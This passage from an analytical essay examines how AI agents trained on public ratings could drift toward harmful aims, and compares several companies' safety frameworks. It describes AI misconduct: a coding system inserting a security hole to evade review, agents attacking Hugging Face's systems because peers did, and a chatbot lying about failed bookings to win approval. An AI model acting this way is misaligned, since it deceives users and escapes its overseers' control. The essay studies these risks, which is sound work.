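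Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from dangerous capabilities. Since September 2025, it has included a level for harmful manipulation, covering models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs in high-stakes situations. Shah and colleagues explain that developers can't test for dangerous capabilities constantly, so they repeat the tests after a set increase in effective computing power or a set number of months. A crowd can change what a model pursues with very little computing power, so the change might not trigger a new test. A test scheduled by months would still happen, but it would measure the model's capabilities rather than the preferences it has acquired.

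Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise ties safeguards mainly to capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or automating AI research. Its third version, from February 2026, added regular risk reports. Anthropic has also published assessments of whether its models might sabotage its work. These could in principle catch a harmful aim of any origin, but only if it led to something like sabotage.

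The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to a real trigger for reassessing risk. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models must update their risk reports when further training materially changes what a model can do or tends to do. They must also collect feedback after release and make someone responsible for managing each systemic risk.

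| Framework | Would slow change through feedback trigger a test? | Would it cross a threshold? | Who would be responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possibly, under its planned rules for training runs | Not unless the harm became severe | An internal safety group advises and the leadership decides, for listed risks |
| Google DeepMind | Only through routine tests of capability | No | Internal safety councils, for listed risks |
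| Anthropic | Possibly, through its regular risk reports | Not unless it led to sabotage or a listed danger | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| EU code | Yes, if the change is material | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | A risk owner whom the developer appoints |

No single update in a slow drift is "material", so the change would count as material under the code only if the developer compared each version with a fixed starting point.

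The code also wouldn't bind Riverwatch's company. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Weekly training on likes uses a tiny fraction of that. Meta, which has published more than most companies about training on users' reactions, declined to sign the code in July 2025, although the AI Act still applies to the company.

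These gaps support the fifth premise, but they may not be a fault in the frameworks. Shah and colleagues argue that companies should handle most risks by releasing a system in stages, watching for problems and correcting them, and should save heavier precautions for harms too severe to let happen even once. A local news agent that exaggerates is clearly a risk that companies can handle in stages. The gaps would be serious only if crowd steering could also cause harms that require the heavier precautions.

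### What a catastrophic case would need

Suppose 20 million people each let the same AI agent manage $5,000 of their savings, a total of $100 billion. They rate it every month, and the developer trains it on the ratings. People like steady gains, so the agent learns to favour investments that pay a little nearly every month but occasionally lose a great deal, and to describe them as safe. The ratings are excellent for three years. Then prices fall, and all the copies decide to sell on the same morning because they have the same weights.

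A loss of 1% would reach OpenAI's $1 billion threshold, and a loss of 30% would cost savers $30 billion. No user was reckless, and for three years each monthly rating was a fair response to that month's result. The example also shows why scale itself matters. Critch and Russell point out that it is harmless for a bot to persuade one person to have lunch in Central Park, but a million copies giving the same advice would fill the park.

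The case depends on six conditions, and they hold to different degrees in late 2026.

| Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The agent is highly capable | Yes |
| It has real authority | In some areas |
| It learns from the public | In some products, but least in the most capable agents |
| One set of weights serves everyone | Yes, for most large services |
| People notice the change late | Plausible if the change is slow |
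| The change is hard to reverse | Usually not for the model, but often for its consequences |

Capability is the easiest to establish. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model with these skills could do far more damage than Riverwatch if it pursued a harmful aim.

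AI agents are gaining authority unevenly. Hammond and colleagues noted in early 2025 that groups of agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders, though such uses were still fairly rare. These agents don't usually learn from public ratings. Agents that learn from users, such as Cursor's Composer, mostly work within one customer's files, so a mistake affects that customer first.

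No publicly known agent meets all six conditions, but commercial pressure could produce one that does. A company that gives its agent more authority will want the agent to suit its customers, and training it on their reactions is a cheap way to achieve that. A larger customer base also provides more feedback and leaves more people dependent on the same weights.

Even the savings agent would not threaten humanity's survival. To do that, a crowd-trained agent would probably have to hide its aim and resist correction. Shah and colleagues describe how this might happen with a coding system that is rewarded when the company deploys its code. The system learns to pursue deployment, whether or not the code is good. Once it has more permissions, it slips in a security hole that lets it deploy code without review.

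Likes could in principle play the same role as the coding reward, but Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen this kind of training error produce a goal that a model pursued over a long period. Later experiments showed that one OpenAI model tried to please whoever graded it, which is far from a secret long-term plan. The idea that a crowd could produce such a plan by accident remains speculative.

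Agents may also copy one another's harmful actions. Großmann quotes METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but carried on, reasoning that the task was impossible and noting "peers doing it". The pressure came from other agents during one piece of work, and there is no sign that it gave the agent a lasting aim, so this was not crowd steering. But it suggests that a capable agent can recognise that an action is out of bounds and still take it because other agents are doing so.

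### Slower routes to catastrophe

Some researchers think AI could do enormous harm without any single disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, attention and support. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions could slowly stop responding to human needs, even if no AI system seeks power.

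*Gradual Disempowerment* describes almost the reverse of crowd steering. Its danger is that people lose their influence over the systems around them, whereas Riverwatch went wrong because its followers had a great deal of influence that they didn't know about. A reformer who worried only about disempowerment might recommend giving the public more say over AI through ratings. The Riverwatch case suggests that the kind of influence matters, because its followers could push the agent in a direction but couldn't see where it was going or decide to stop it.

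The two problems could still reinforce each other. People might hand more decisions to an agent because it has learned to win their approval, and then lose the skill or confidence to judge it. Shah and colleagues classify gradual loss of control as a structural risk and leave it outside their technical plan, because addressing it would require new norms or institutions as well as better models.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which an AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. Crowd steering fits the accumulative category more easily. Suppose dozens of local agents spend two years exaggerating small changes in water quality. Many residents stop believing warnings, so when a factory spill poisons the supply, they ignore the alert and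 drink the water.

No single agent in that example would come near OpenAI's threshold, and anyone using a framework that considers one model and one incident at a time would find only minor faults until the spill. But accumulative arguments are hard to test, because almost any harm could contribute to the total. To make the case for crowd steering, researchers would need to show that trust fell where such agents operated and that people then ignored real warnings, which nobody has done yet.

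### Three replies

The most obvious way to prevent a catastrophe is for the operator to go back to an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. That example is good evidence that a rollback works for sudden changes, but not that it works for slow ones. A rollback also fails if the developer has published the weights, since other people will keep their copies.

More importantly, a rollback restores the model but does not undo what it has already done. The developer of the savings agent could reinstall a three-year-old version within hours of the crash, but the savers would still have lost their money. The evidence therefore supports relying on rollback for faults that people notice before the agent does something irreversible. For agents with real authority, limits on what they can do in one day may be more useful than a fast rollback.

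Another reply is that people's approval mostly changes how a model talks. Meta's experiment supports this for chatbots, since training on heart reactions mainly made the model more cheerful and too quick to say goodbye. If most crowd steering had effects like these, it would be only a nuisance.

The reply is less convincing for agents. Training Cursor's Composer on live use affected when it edited code, and in simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot trained for approval learned to lie about failed bookings. Neither change came from a real crowd's preferences, so these cases show that such changes can happen, but not how often. Tone can also do damage by itself, as when ChatGPT confirmed people's delusions.

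The best-supported reply is that the most capable agents learn largely from tasks with checkable answers, as accounts from Alibaba's Qwen team and Cursor suggest. Today's strongest coding agents therefore probably don't get their aims from the public, although agents can also learn bad aims from the checks themselves.

However, the reply applies only to the developer's training, and an operator can train the model further. Riverwatch's company could buy a model that had learned almost entirely from checked tasks and then train it on likes every week. The agent would keep most of its skills, but its followers' likes would change what it used those skills for. No published experiment shows how far training on a crowd's reactions could redirect one of the strongest models.

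Checks also work only where someone can find out fairly soon whether the agent did well. A program runs or crashes within minutes, but savers may need years to learn whether their investments were safe, and a monthly rating is much easier to collect. Developers of agents that handle money, health or news will therefore be under more pressure to train on approval than developers of coding agents, and they will get less help from the checks that protect coding agents.
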